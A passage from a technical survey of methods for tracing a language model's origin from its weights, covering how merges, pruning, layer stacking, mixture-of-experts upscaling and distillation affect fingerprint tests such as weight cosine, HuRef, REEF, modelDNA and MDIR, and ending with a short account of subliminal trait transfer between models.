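All these scores are far above those of unrelated models, but the base scores as high as the parents. The ranking can even be wrong when three such fine-tunes are merged equally. Each parent's cosine with the merge is then 0.9967, while a fine-tune that had no part in the merge, but whose update is only 2% as long as the base, would score 0.9981.

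*REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) both compared EvoLLM-JP-7B, a merge of one Japanese model and two mathematics models, with its three parents. The SELF method multiplies the query and key matrices of the first eight layers and lists the largest singular values and eigenvalues of the products. It then adds up the differences between two models' lists, so a low score means the models are similar.

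| Measure | Shisa Gamma | WizardMath | Abel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight cosine | 0.9992 | 0.9990 | 0.9989 |
| HuRef | 0.9992 | 0.9988 | 0.9988 |
| REEF | 0.964 | 0.953 | 0.937 |
| SELF distance | 2.11 | 2.15 | 2.19 |

SELF counts any score below 24 as related, and all three parents are well below that threshold. The cosines also imply that the parents are related to one another. Each is within 2.7 degrees of the merge, so any two are at most 5.4 degrees apart, a cosine of at least 0.995. Neither study compared EvoLLM-JP with a member of the family that was not part of the merge, so the scores are good evidence that it comes from this family but hardly any evidence that these three models are its parents.

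Chen and colleagues included the base in a similar test. They merged two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by slerp, and their Trace score was 1.000 for the base and both parents. Subspace alignment was 0.978 and 0.972 for the parents and 0.965 for the base. This correctly ranks the parents above the base, but the gap is small and comes from a single merge.

When parents contribute unequally to a merge, the merged weights can be noticeably closer to one of them. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merges a vision-language model with a version adapted to control robots, and reports cosine similarities separately for 602 weight matrices. The merged model was consistently closer to the robot version than to the original, and closer to each parent than the parents were to each other. The second pattern does not prove a merge, because a base model is also usually closer to two of its fine-tunes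 than they are to each other.

Some developers use "merging" for a process that combines models' outputs instead of their weights. FuseLLM-7B, for example, is described as a merge of Llama 2 7B, OpenLLaMA and MPT 7B. In the REEF study, its weights had a cosine similarity of 0.9997 with Llama 2's, 0.02 with OpenLLaMA's and 0.00 with MPT's, so only Llama 2 appears to have contributed weights.

### Recovering the shares

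A tester who has a list of candidate parents can try to work out how much each contributed. Bin Adil and Aamir do this with modelDNA, which samples the same positions from every model of the same shape. Sampling doesn't disturb a weighted sum, so if *y* is the sample from the suspect and *x*ᵢ the sample from candidate *i*, a merge should satisfy

*y* ≈ Σ αᵢ*x*ᵢ.

Bin Adil and Aamir report that ordinary least squares fails in practice to find the shares αᵢ. It chooses the shares that minimize the squared difference between the two sides, but very different shares fit almost equally well. This happens because each candidate's sample consists mostly of the shared base, which makes the samples nearly collinear, with cosines of 0.99 and above. For two fine-tunes whose updates are 2% as long as the base, a 70/30 merge and a 30/70 merge have a cosine above 0.9999 with each other.

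Their solution is to require the shares to add up to 1. Let *x*₀ be one of the candidates, preferably the base. Its share is then 1 minus the sum of the others, and substituting that into the equation gives

*y* − *x*₀ ≈ Σ αᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x*₀).

The right-hand side no longer includes the base, only the updates. Updates from separate fine-tuning runs are usually nearly at right angles to each other, so their shares are easy to tell apart.

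For example, take a base with the weights (10, 10, 10) and two fine-tunes with the weights (11, 10, 10) and (10, 12, 10). A suspect has the weights (10.7, 10.6, 10). Subtracting the base leaves (0.7, 0.6, 0) for the suspect, and (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) for the fine-tunes. The fine-tunes' shares must be 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1 and leave nothing for the base.

The constraint probably helps mainly with numerical precision. With exact arithmetic, ordinary least squares would also find shares that sum to almost exactly 1, since any other total would fit the large shared part badly. Subtracting the base first keeps rounding errors in that part from hiding the small differences that reveal the mixture.

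### Telling a merge from a sibling

A least-squares fit always returns some shares, even if the suspect isn't a merge. A high cosine between the suspect and the fitted mixture proves little, because almost any mixture of models from the family would have one. Bin Adil and Aamir instead use the residual, the part of the suspect's weights that the fit leaves unexplained. They measure how much of the residual left by the best single candidate disappears when the fit can mix candidates.

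An exact merge scores near 1 on this measure, and a merge fine-tuned afterwards scores around 0.4. A sibling, a separate fine-tune of the same base, still scores around 0.25. The tool classifies a suspect model as a merge only if it scores 0.30 or above.

Siblings score above zero because the average of two fine-tunes is closer to the base than either fine-tune is, and therefore closer to other members of the family. Suppose the suspect and two candidates are fine-tuned from the same base, with updates of length 1 at right angles to each other. The squared distance from the suspect to either candidate is 2, but to the candidates' average it is 1.5, so mixing removes a quarter of the squared residual even though neither candidate is a parent. If the base is also on the list, it is the best single match, at a squared distance of 1, and adding the two candidates doesn't improve on it. Testers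 should therefore include the base whenever they have it.

### Three tests against known recipes

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on two merges with published recipes and on a model derived from one of them.

NeuralPipe-7B-slerp merges two fine-tunes of Mistral 7B in proportions that vary with depth. The published mixing ratio passes through 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 at evenly spaced points across the 32 layers for the attention matrices, and through 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for the matrices around the hidden units. Fitting the ratio separately in each layer recovered both curves, with correlations of 0.999 for attention and 0.970 for the hidden-unit matrices. The largest error in the attention curve was 0.048. The hidden-unit curve was visibly wrong only in the first layer, where the parents are too similar for the data to determine the ratio.

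A single fit to all the layers gave shares of 0.644 and 0.356 and removed 78% of the residual left by the best single parent. The fit correctly identified a merge, but the shares are misleading because both published curves average about 0.5. The discrepancy probably arises because least squares gives more weight to layers where the parents differ more. The recipe also mixes the scaling factors at a constant 0.5, and the tool detected that they did not follow the other curves. Fitting layers and matrix types separately is therefore worthwhile before quoting an overall share.

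Monarch-7B combines three fine-tunes using DARE and TIES together, with a density of 0.6.

| | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Parent 3 | Base |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published share | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Recovered share | 0.371 | 0.347 | 0.291 | −0.01 |

The recovered shares are within 0.011 of the published ones, but the tool did not classify Monarch as a merge. The mixture removed only 21.9% of the residual, less than a sibling typically removes. DARE's random noise stays in the residual whatever the fitted shares are. Two of the parents' updates are also correlated at 0.987, so adding the second to the fit removes little more of the residual.

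The shares were accurate despite the noise because DARE's noise is random at each position and almost cancels out over about half a million sampled weights. The updates of the two similar parents differ by a vector about 16% as long as either update, and the split between them can be estimated only from that difference. Even so, by a rough calculation, the noise should shift the split by less than 0.01. The residual measures the noise's total size, which doesn't cancel, so the shares can be accurate even when a large residual makes the evidence for a merge look weak.

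AlphaMonarch-7B is a descendant of Monarch. When the candidates were Monarch and two decoys, the fit gave Monarch a share of 1.000 and the decoys roughly 0, and the tool correctly reported a single parent. In another run, Bin Adil and Aamir included some of AlphaMonarch's more distant ancestors as candidates but left out Monarch. The fit divided the shares among those ancestors, with 0.44 going to one grandparent. The tool again did not report a merge. The 0.44 reflects what AlphaMonarch inherited through Monarch, so it would be wrong to read it as part of a merge recipe.

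### Grafts and small shares

A developer can also copy some layers from one model into another, which is called grafting. Thakur and Khoury tested grafts and linear merges on small networks with 16 layers. They produced 40 pairs by copying 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 layers from a reference network into an independent one, or by averaging the two networks with a share of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 for the reference.

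The centred residual score rose with the inherited share, with a rank correlation of 0.96 for both grafts and merges. Plain cosine similarity between the weights did just as well, with correlations of 0.98 for grafts and 0.96 for merges. Comparing singular values worked for grafts (0.99) but not for merges (0.23). Copying a layer preserves its singular values, whereas averaging two unrelated matrices produces new ones.

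The overall score cannot distinguish a merge from a graft, in which some layers are copied and the rest are unrelated. If eight of 16 layers are exact copies, a graft has an average centred score of 0.5. An equal merge of two unrelated networks should also score about 0.5, because the score compares products of two matrices and the cosine for each matrix is 0.71. The scores for single layers do distinguish them, because a graft's layers each score near 1 or 0, while a merge's layers all have similar scores.

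A very small share of merged weights can escape detection. LeaFBench includes the model dot-v2.7, which merges in a small proportion of TinyLlama's weights. Zhang and colleagues found that SELF and the other methods they tested all missed the relation. Thakur and Khoury labelled a pair as related only if the reference had supplied at least half the weights, so their near-perfect detection rates provide little evidence about shares this small.

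### What can spoil the fit

Merged models often have correlated parents, because people merge models that are already merges or fine-tunes of each other. If two candidates' updates were identical, any way of dividing the credit between them would fit equally well. ModelDNA warns the user when the correlation between two updates exceeds 0.95. In that case, the two candidates' combined share is more reliable than their individual shares, although the individual shares happened to be accurate for Monarch.

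A missing candidate is harder to notice, because the fit can assign part of its contribution to related candidates. A large residual can indicate a missing candidate, but DARE and later training also cause large residuals. If the tester knows the recipe and has every parent except one, they can estimate the missing parent's weights by subtracting the known parents' contributions and dividing the remainder by the missing parent's share. *Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* derives the same rule. The division amplifies any noise from DARE, so a parent with a small share is hard to reconstruct.

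Training after the merge adds an update that no candidate explains. Suppose someone merges two fine-tunes equally and then trains the result until the new update is as long as each parent's. If all the updates are at right angles, fitting a mix of the parents removes only a third of the squared residual, barely enough for modelDNA to report a merge. The fitted shares should still be close to 0.5, because the new update is no closer to one parent's update than to the other's. If the new training data resembles one parent's, that parent's share may be too high.

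Finally, the fit only works if every model has the same layers in the same places. Some merges stack layers from several parents to make a deeper model, and modelDNA rejects these. The copied layers still contain their parents' weights, but the tester first has to find out where each layer came from.

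## Pruning and changes of architecture

Pruning removes some of a model's weights to reduce its memory use or make it run faster. A developer can set individual weights to zero, which leaves every matrix the same shape, or delete whole hidden units, residual stream positions or layers. Most developers then retrain the pruned model to recover lost quality. Zeroing weights does little to hide a model's origin. Deletion defeats tests that compare weights position by position, but tests that first match the corresponding parts of the two models usually still succeed. Retraining gradually changes the surviving weights, as any further training does.

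### Setting weights to zero

Let *w* be the base's weight vector and *p* the pruned copy. Each entry of *p* is either the base's weight or zero, so the dot product of *w* and *p* is just ‖*p*‖². Therefore

cos(*w*, *p*) = ‖*p*‖² / (‖*w*‖ ‖*p*‖) = ‖*p*‖ / ‖*w*‖.

The cosine between the base's weights and the pruned weights is the square root of the share of the base's total squared weight that survives pruning. For example, the squares of the weights (6, −3, 2) add up to 49. Zeroing the two smaller weights leaves 36, so the cosine is √(36/49), or about 0.86, even though two of the three weights are gone.

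The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights, which contribute least to the sum of squared weights. If the weights follow a normal distribution centered on zero, and pruning removes all those within *t* standard deviations of zero, leaving a fraction *s* of the weights, then the share of the sum of squares that remains is *s* + 2*t*φ(*t*), where φ is the standard normal density. Removing the same number of weights at random leaves a share of only *s* on average.

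| Weights removed | Cosine, smallest removed first | Cosine, random removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| 70% | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 0.10 |

*AttnDiff* reports cosine similarities of 0.956 to 0.962 between the weights of Llama 2 7B and those of three copies pruned by different methods. This is about what the calculation predicts for removing half the weights.

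Thakur and Khoury tested magnitude pruning with their centred residual score. Because the score compares products of matrices, it should equal the share of the sum of squared weights that survives pruning, rather than the square root of that share. For normally distributed weights, that gives 0.78 with 70% of the weights removed and 0.56 with 85% removed. The lowest scores measured for pruned models were 0.855 for small GPT-2-style models at 70% and 0.58 for much smaller networks at 85%. The first is higher than predicted, possibly because trained weights include more very large values than a normal distribution does. Unrelated models scored at most 0.004 and 0.20 respectively. In a third experiment, they removed up to 80% of an image classifier's weights, and no descendant scored below 0.695.

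Sparsity alone therefore rarely erases the relation. A developer would have to remove so many weights that the model would probably stop working first.

A tester can improve on the plain cosine by computing it only over the positions where the suspect's weights are not zero. If nobody has retrained the model or adjusted its remaining weights, those weights equal the base's and the cosine is 1. The positions of the zeros are also evidence, because magnitude pruning sets the base's smallest weights to zero, whereas an independent model's zeros should fall on small and large base weights about equally often.

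If the developer retrains the pruned model, the effects of pruning and retraining on the cosine multiply. If the update is *r* times as long as the pruned vector and at right angles to the base's weights, the cosine is the value in the table divided by √(1 + *r*²). For example, removing the smallest half of the weights and then adding such an update with *r* = 1 gives a cosine of 0.68.

### Why deletion defeats a position-by-position comparison

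Suppose a layer has hidden units A, B, C, D and E, and a developer deletes B. The new model's units are A, C, D and E. Comparing the two models position by position then matches A with A, but B with C, C with D and D with E, even though the surviving units may have exactly their old weights.

The more hidden units pruning deletes, the fewer still line up with the original model's. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 8,192 of the 14,336 hidden units in each layer (57%). If it had chosen which units to keep at random, only 1.3 on average would come before the first deleted unit and so keep their original positions. Plain cosine similarity isn't defined for matrices of different shapes, and cutting the larger matrix down to the smaller one's size would mostly compare unrelated rows.

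Deleting residual stream positions shifts the columns or rows of every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it. Deleting layers shifts the layer numbers. In both cases the tester has to find out which parts survived and can then compare them as usual.

The centred residual signature is a partial exception. It sums over a layer's hidden units, so a tester could still compute it if a developer had deleted only hidden units. If all units were equally important and 57% were left, the score should be about √0.57, or 0.76. But the two models must have the same depth and residual stream width, and Thakur and Khoury tested the signature only on models with some weights set to zero.

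### Tracing layers across models of different sizes

Zhu and colleagues compared each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B with each of the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B, using their gate-and-up test, which matches hidden units by their activations. They counted a pair of layers as matching if its score was below 10⁻⁴.

Every layer of the smaller model matched exactly one layer of the larger one, in the same order. Layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match, so Meta seems to have dropped every sixth layer starting with layer 11. The other 868 pairs of layers serve as controls, since different layers of a model start from separate random weights. None scored below the threshold, and one would expect only about 0.09 false matches among 896 unrelated pairs.

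The matching also identifies which hidden units Meta kept. In the first layer, the smaller model's 8,192 units matched units spread throughout the larger model's 14,336, so Meta had not simply kept the first 8,192.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison for four other pruned models. In the table, arrows lead from the base's dimensions to the pruned model's.

| Pruned model | Base | Layers | Residual stream positions | Hidden units per layer | Layers traced |
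| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 → 28 | 4,096 → 3,072 | 14,336 → 8,192 | 28 of 28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 → 16 | 4,096 → 2,048 | 14,336 → 8,192 | 13 of 16 |
| Sheared LLaMA 2.7B | Llama 2 7B | 32 → 32 | 4,096 → 2,560 | 11,008 → 6,912 | 32 of 32 |
| Sheared LLaMA 1.3B | Llama 2 7B | 32 → 24 | 4,096 → 2,048 | 11,008 → 5,504 | 23 of 24 |
| Minitron 4B Depth | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 → 16 | unchanged | unchanged | 16 of 16 |

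Llama 3.2 1B is the most heavily pruned. Its hidden-unit matrices have a seventh as many weights as those of Llama 3.1 8B. The gate-and-up test found no match for its layers 12, 13 and 14.

Zhang and Goldstein traced the same model with MDIR, comparing the value matrices of the attention layers instead of the hidden units. They matched all 16 layers to layers 1 to 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 21, 24, 27 and 30 to 32 of the larger model, counting from 1. Their results agree with all 13 matches that Zhu and colleagues found and add the missing three. Two methods that use different weights are unlikely to agree this closely by chance, so their agreement is better evidence than a small p-value from either.

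MDIR's comparison of the two models' embeddings gave a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸. Zhang and Goldstein derive their formula for models of equal width, so this p-value should be taken even less literally than usual. A plot of the matched residual stream positions is easier to interpret. The matches form an irregular line with a slope of about one half, which means Meta kept roughly every second position, in the original order.

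The evidence is weaker for the smaller of the two Sheared LLaMA models. All 32 layers of the 2.7B model matched their counterparts in Llama 2 with scores below 10⁻⁹⁰, whereas Zhu and colleagues used a threshold of 10⁻⁵ for the 1.3B model. The eleventh layer of the 1.3B model matched no layer of Llama 2. The layers on either side of it came from layers 12 and 16, so it probably came from layer 13, 14 or 15.

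Minitron 4B Depth, NVIDIA's pruned version of Llama 3.1 8B, is a much easier case. It consists of Llama's layers 1 to 15 and layer 32, all at their original width, and each matched with a score below 10⁻⁹⁰. Since the first 15 layers kept their shapes and positions, even plain weight cosine should identify them if the tester compares one layer at a time. A tool that compares only whole models would reject the pair because the layer counts differ.

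Two models pruned from the same base also match each other. Zhu and colleagues compared imitations of the hidden-unit part of the first layer in Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and got a score of 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰.

### Why some fingerprints collapse and others don't

*AttnDiff* reports that fingerprints based on a model's parameters collapse under aggressive structured pruning (the deletion of whole units or layers), which seems at first to contradict these results. Its examples include the same Sheared LLaMA models just after pruning, after retraining, and after fine-tuning on conversations.

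| Model and stage | Weight cosine | HuRef | REEF | AttnDiff's own score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3B, pruned | 0.000 | 0.493 | 0.937 | 0.988 |
| 1.3B, retrained | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.968 | 0.994 |
| 1.3B, chat | 0.000 | 0.351 | 0.971 | 0.990 |
| 2.7B, pruned | 0.000 | 0.606 | 0.928 | 0.993 |
| 2.7B, retrained | 0.000 | 0.458 | 0.970 | 0.995 |
| 2.7B, chat | 0.000 | 0.455 | 0.999 | 0.994 |

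The weight cosines are zero to four decimal places for all six models. Actual comparisons of unrelated weights rarely give such exact zeros, so the matrices probably had different shapes and the software could not compare them. If so, the zeros are not evidence about whether the weights are related. A tester who sees a score of exactly zero should check the shapes before drawing any conclusion.

HuRef can compare models of different widths because its tables have one row and one column per token. But each entry is a sum over pairs of residual stream positions, and pruning removes many of those pairs. The 1.3B model has half the base model's positions and therefore a quarter of the pairs. If all pairs contribute about equally and independently, the cosine should be √(1/4), or 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.625 for the 2.7B model, which has 62.5% of the positions.

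The scores measured just after pruning, 0.493 and 0.606, are surprisingly close to that estimate. The agreement is partly luck, because the estimate ignores two effects that work in opposite directions. Deleting hidden units and attention heads should lower the score, while developers' efforts to keep the most important positions should raise it.

Retraining then reduced HuRef's scores to 0.71 and 0.76 times their previous values. If all four matrices in HuRef's products changed by the same relative amount, these reductions correspond to an update with about 0.4 times the norm of the surviving weights. Fine-tuning on conversations had almost no further effect on the scores.

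HuRef's score therefore fell, but not to zero. However, unrelated models can also score fairly high. In the same study, HuRef gave 0.25 for FuseLLM-7B and OpenLLaMA, whose weights appear to be unrelated. A score of 0.35 is not far enough above that to be convincing by itself.

*AttnDiff*'s own method compares how models' attention patterns respond to small changes in a prompt, rather than comparing weights. It uses 60 pairs of prompts that differ by one word, such as one saying that parallel lines never intersect and one saying that they always do. For each pair, it records the three largest singular values of the change in each head's attention pattern. It then uses CKA to compare how the 60 pairs relate to one another in each model. This comparison depends on the number of prompts, not on the number of layers or heads, so it can still be made after parts of the model are deleted. REEF,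 which applies CKA to activations, has the same advantage.

The drawback is that models with unrelated weights can also score highly. AttnDiff gave FuseLLM scores of 0.80 with OpenLLaMA and 0.79 with MPT 7B. In a test on 36 related and 33 unrelated models, a threshold of 0.25 identified every related model but also, going by the reported precision, flagged eight unrelated ones. A threshold of 0.9 flagged no unrelated models but missed eight related ones. Zhang and Goldstein found that REEF also gave scores above 0.9 to some pairs of layers from Llama 3.1 8B and the independently developed Qwen3 8B. It gave high scores to so many pairs of layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B that it could not show which layers corresponded.

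For a pruned suspect model, weight cosine fails because it needs matching shapes and positions, and HuRef weakens because it adds up contributions that pruning has partly removed. The gate-and-up test and MDIR work better because they locate the surviving parts and measure the match on those. AttnDiff and REEF are useful for screening candidates, but a high score from either should lead to a comparison of the weights.

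### Making a model larger

Developers also build larger models from smaller ones, for example by turning an ordinary, or "dense", model into a mixture of experts. Each layer of a mixture of experts has several groups of hidden units, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Starting from a trained dense model saves much of the computation needed to train from scratch.

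Alibaba made Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B this way from Qwen1.5 1.8B. The embeddings and attention matrices can keep their shapes in this kind of conversion, and Zhang and Goldstein found that they also kept their order. MDIR gave a p-value of 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹ for this pair, much smaller than the 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ for Llama 3.2 1B. It also matched the larger Qwen2-57B-A14B with its dense parent, Qwen2 7B.

The experts are harder to compare because a developer can initialize them in different ways. If each expert started as a full copy of the hidden units in the corresponding dense layer, it should match all of them. If the developer divided the hidden units among the experts, each expert should match only some of them. The tester should therefore compare every expert with that whole layer, and should not expect one particular expert to be the original.

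Depth upscaling makes a model larger by repeating layers. SOLAR 10.7B has 48 layers, which its developers took from the 32-layer Mistral 7B. Zhang and Goldstein used the value matrices to identify SOLAR's layers as Mistral's first 24 followed by its last 24, which agrees with SOLAR's technical report. Layers 9 to 24 of Mistral therefore appear twice. A method that pairs layers one to one can match at most 32 of SOLAR's 48 layers, so the tester needs to allow one base layer to match two layers in the suspect model.

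Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA cannot handle stacked layers. It returned no match for SOLAR, even though SOLAR's first 24 layers are numbered as they are in Mistral.

A developer can also replace part of the architecture. MDIR matched two RWKV-7 models, which use a recurrent mechanism instead of attention, with the earlier RWKV models they were upgraded from. StripedHyena-Nous-7B combines parts of Mistral 7B with layers of a different kind. Zhu and colleagues compared the two models' embeddings and first layers, one matrix at a time.

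| Matrix | p-value |
| --- | --- |
| Attention query | 6 × 10⁻¹⁹⁰ |
| Attention value | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
| Hidden units, outgoing (*D*) | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁰ |
| Embeddings | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Attention key | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Attention output | 0.01 |
| Hidden units, gate (*G*) | 0.52 |
| Hidden units, up (*U*) | 0.72 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the developers reused the embeddings and some of the attention matrices. Testing only *U*, as is normal in row matching, would have missed the relation in this layer. The strong match for *D* is puzzling, because *D* belongs to the same hidden units as *G* and *U*, neither of which matches. The p-values also need some caution, because the exact guarantee applies to hidden units, whose order is arbitrary. The rows of the embedding matrix follow the tokeniser's order, and attention rows often have fixed roles. Scores for the same matrices in independent models would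 be a useful check.

### How much removal and retraining would be too much?

Deleting parts of a model leaves fewer weights to compare, but the remaining weights are still as similar to the base model's as they were before. Retraining makes them less similar, so it should be the bigger threat to the evidence once the tester has found the surviving parts.

Row matching can tolerate very large updates in unpruned models, and a rough calculation shows how much it might tolerate after pruning. Suppose a developer deletes half of a model's 4,096 residual stream positions, and the tester has correctly matched the rest. With half as many entries in each row, the best of 14,336 wrong matches will typically have a cosine of about 0.09. To lower the correct match's cosine below that, retraining would have to add an update with about 11 times the norm of the surviving weights. For Sheared LLaMA, the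 estimated ratio was 0.4.

A developer could make detection harder by also replacing the embeddings, which MDIR relies on, and the tokeniser, because the gate-and-up test needs activations for the same tokens in both models. If the developer deleted most of the layers and positions, introduced a new vocabulary and then retrained long enough to largely overwrite the old weights, there would probably be too little left to detect. The developer would also lose much of the benefit of starting from an existing model.

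Replacing a single layer does not remove the evidence of a model's origin. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna 7B, a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B, and gave the hidden-unit part of one layer new random weights. They trained these weights for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old part's outputs on random inputs, then repeated this for each of the other 31 layers. The gate-and-up test still matched every replacement with the corresponding layer of Llama 2. The weakest score was about 10⁻²⁶, for a layer whose replacement imitated the original poorly, and the others were all 10⁻¹⁷⁴ or lower.

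This makes the test hard to evade, but it also makes a match harder to interpret. The replacements had inherited no weights, yet training them to reproduce the old outputs seems to have recreated much the same hidden units, perhaps in a different order. A gate-and-up match for one layer therefore cannot show whether a developer copied that layer or trained a new one to imitate it. Comparing the weights directly, or checking layers that nobody had a reason to replace, could help show which happened.

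None of these studies increases pruning and retraining together until detection fails. Thakur and Khoury varied the amount of pruning but did not combine it with retraining. *AttnDiff* comes closest, but it reports scores from before and after retraining for only two sizes of one model family. Among the public models, the nearest result to a failure is that the gate-and-up test could not place three layers in Llama 3.2 1B and one in Sheared LLaMA 1.3B. In both models, the layers it did place were more than enough to identify the base.

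## Distillation, and the evidence that remains after it

The word "distillation" describes what a student model learned from but doesn't specify its starting weights. A developer can start a student from random weights, from the teacher's own layers or from a model unrelated to the teacher, and that choice determines what a comparison of weights can find.

| Where the student's weights started | Example | Model that a weight test can identify |
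| --- | --- | --- |
| A fresh initialisation | Small students trained by Thakur and Khoury | None |
| The teacher's own layers | DistilGPT-2 | The teacher |
| A third model | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | The third model |
| The teacher, except for one retrained layer | Vicuna, as altered by Zhu and colleagues | The teacher |

### A student that starts from random weights

Thakur and Khoury trained small GPT-2-style models on short stories, then trained new student models to imitate them. Half of the students' training objective was to predict the real next token, and the other half was to match the teacher's probability for every possible next token.

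Three students averaged 0.002 with their teachers on the centred residual score, and 21 pairs of independent models averaged 0.003. The students' first choice of next token matched the teacher's 79% of the time, 1.4 percentage points more often than an independent model's did. This gain is small, so the experiment is weak evidence about what much closer imitation would do to the weights.

A symmetry argument gives a better reason to expect the same result in large models. The student trains only on the teacher's outputs, and reordering the teacher's hidden units doesn't change those outputs. A student of the reordered teacher would therefore receive the same training signal and end up with exactly the same weights, so training can't favour the order in which the teacher stores its units. In the three-unit network from the first section, the student would learn to output 17 whether the teacher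 stored its units as A, B, C or as C, A, B.

By this argument, the test with shuffled copies also gives a valid p-value for a distilled student, even though the student is not statistically independent of the teacher whose outputs shaped it. The teacher's real order is no more likely to fit the student than any shuffled order is. The p-value from row matching remains valid for the same reason.

Imitation could raise scores that ignore the order of units. HuRef, for example, compares tables whose rows and columns are tokens. If a student learned to connect the same pairs of tokens as its teacher, the two tables might be somewhat alike even though the models share no weights. A middling HuRef score could therefore come from imitation, but a tiny p-value from row matching could not.

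### A student built from the teacher's layers

DistilGPT-2, which Hugging Face released in 2019, has six layers where GPT-2 has twelve. Hugging Face's training code copies six of GPT-2's layers into the student model, then trains it on GPT-2's outputs.

Zhu and colleagues compared the first layers of DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2. Neither model has gates, so they used gated imitations of those layers. The gate-and-up test gave a p-value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁶³, about as strong a match as for an ordinary fine-tune of GPT-2. Comparing DistilGPT-2 with OpenAI's original GPT, which is independent of it, gave a p-value of 0.77.

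When a student starts with layers copied from its teacher, the evidence comes from those layers, and distillation affects them like any other further training. Pruned students such as Minitron are similar, because their developers cut down the teacher and then train what is left on the original teacher's outputs. "Distilled from GPT-2" could therefore describe a model built from GPT-2's weights or one that contains none of them.

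### A student fine-tuned from a third model

DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answers from its own model R1. Chen and colleagues compared the distilled model with its base and got a Trace score of 0.999, as high as for ordinary fine-tunes.

He and colleagues compared the student with Qwen2.5 7B Instruct instead. Their gate-matrix test gave 0.985, far above the scores of unrelated pairs. DeepSeek did not start from the Instruct model, so this result identifies the Qwen2.5 family but not the student's parent. The test can hardly tell members of that family apart, since it also gave 0.986 for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

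The student's subspace alignment with its real base was only 0.401. The query matrices and the three matrices around the hidden units all scored between 0.11 and 0.13. This low alignment is not evidence of R1's influence, because rounding a model to 4 bits lowered the score even further with no teacher involved.

No weight test can find R1 in this student, because the student contains none of R1's weights. R1 influenced only the changes that training made to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's weights. A different teacher would have produced different changes, but to recognise a teacher from them, the tester would have to train several copies of the same Qwen checkpoint for comparison, each on a different teacher's answers to the same questions. If the questions differed too, the tester might detect the subject matter instead of the teacher.

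### One layer retrained to copy the original

The Vicuna experiment from the previous section is a small-scale example of distillation. Zhu and colleagues trained a new network to replace the hidden units of one layer. The new network had twice as many hidden units as the old one, yet the gate-and-up test still matched it with Llama 2.

This is probably because the rest of the model stayed the same, so the new network has to take its input from the old residual stream and write its output back to the same positions. A student trained entirely from scratch shares only the tokens and their probabilities with its teacher, and can arrange the information in between differently.

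With the input and output positions fixed, there are few ways to compute the same thing. The old part computes

Σ *d*ᵢ σ(*g*ᵢ·*x*)(*u*ᵢ·*x*),

where *g*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ are hidden unit *i*'s rows of the gate and up matrices, and *d*ᵢ is its column of the outgoing matrix. To reproduce this sum for every input *x*, a new network will generally need units with nearly the same directions *g*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ. It can store them in any order, and it can double *u*ᵢ if it halves *d*ᵢ. Neither change affects the test, which searches for the best pairing of units and compares them by cosine.

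If this explanation is right, closer copies should match more strongly. They mostly do:

| Retrained layer | Final imitation error | Gate-and-up score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 10⁻⁶¹⁴ |
| 1 | 0.0048 | 10⁻⁴⁷⁹ |
| 14 | 0.0066 | 10⁻³²³ |
| 32 | 0.0114 | 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |
| 2 | 0.012 | 10⁻⁴⁸⁵ |
| 31 | 2.313 | 10⁻²⁶ |

Layer 2 is the clearest exception. The errors also depend on the size of each layer's outputs, so they are not perfectly comparable.

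The results for GPT-2 fit the same explanation. Each comparison was between two networks newly trained to imitate layers, and the networks matched when those layers were related.

A tester could also ignore the retrained layer. The hidden-unit matrices of one layer hold about 135 million of Vicuna's 6.7 billion weights, or 2%. Someone who replaced those matrices in all 32 layers would still leave the attention matrices and the embeddings in place, about 36% of the original weights.

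### Subliminal learning

Imitating a teacher can move a student's weights towards the teacher's if both started from the same weights. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) report the best-known evidence in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, filtered out any other text, and fine-tuned a student on the lists. When both models were versions of GPT-4.1 nano, the student named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60% of its answers, up from 12%.

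Other traits passed to students in the same way, including through code and written reasoning. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. One exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which, according to OpenAI's developers, share an initialisation.

A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student both start at weights θ₀, and the teacher then moves by a small update *u*. Let *J* be the matrix of slopes that says how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about *Ju*. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by η*J*ᵀ*Ju*, where η is the learning rate. The dot product of that step with the teacher's update is

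*u*·(η*J*ᵀ*Ju*) = η‖*Ju*‖²,

which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the teacher, or at worst sideways, whatever inputs the training uses.

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the single output *w*₁ + 2*w*₂. An update of (1, 0) raises the teacher's output by 1. The student reduces the gap between its output and the teacher's by moving in the direction (1, 2), which differs from the teacher's direction but has a component along it.

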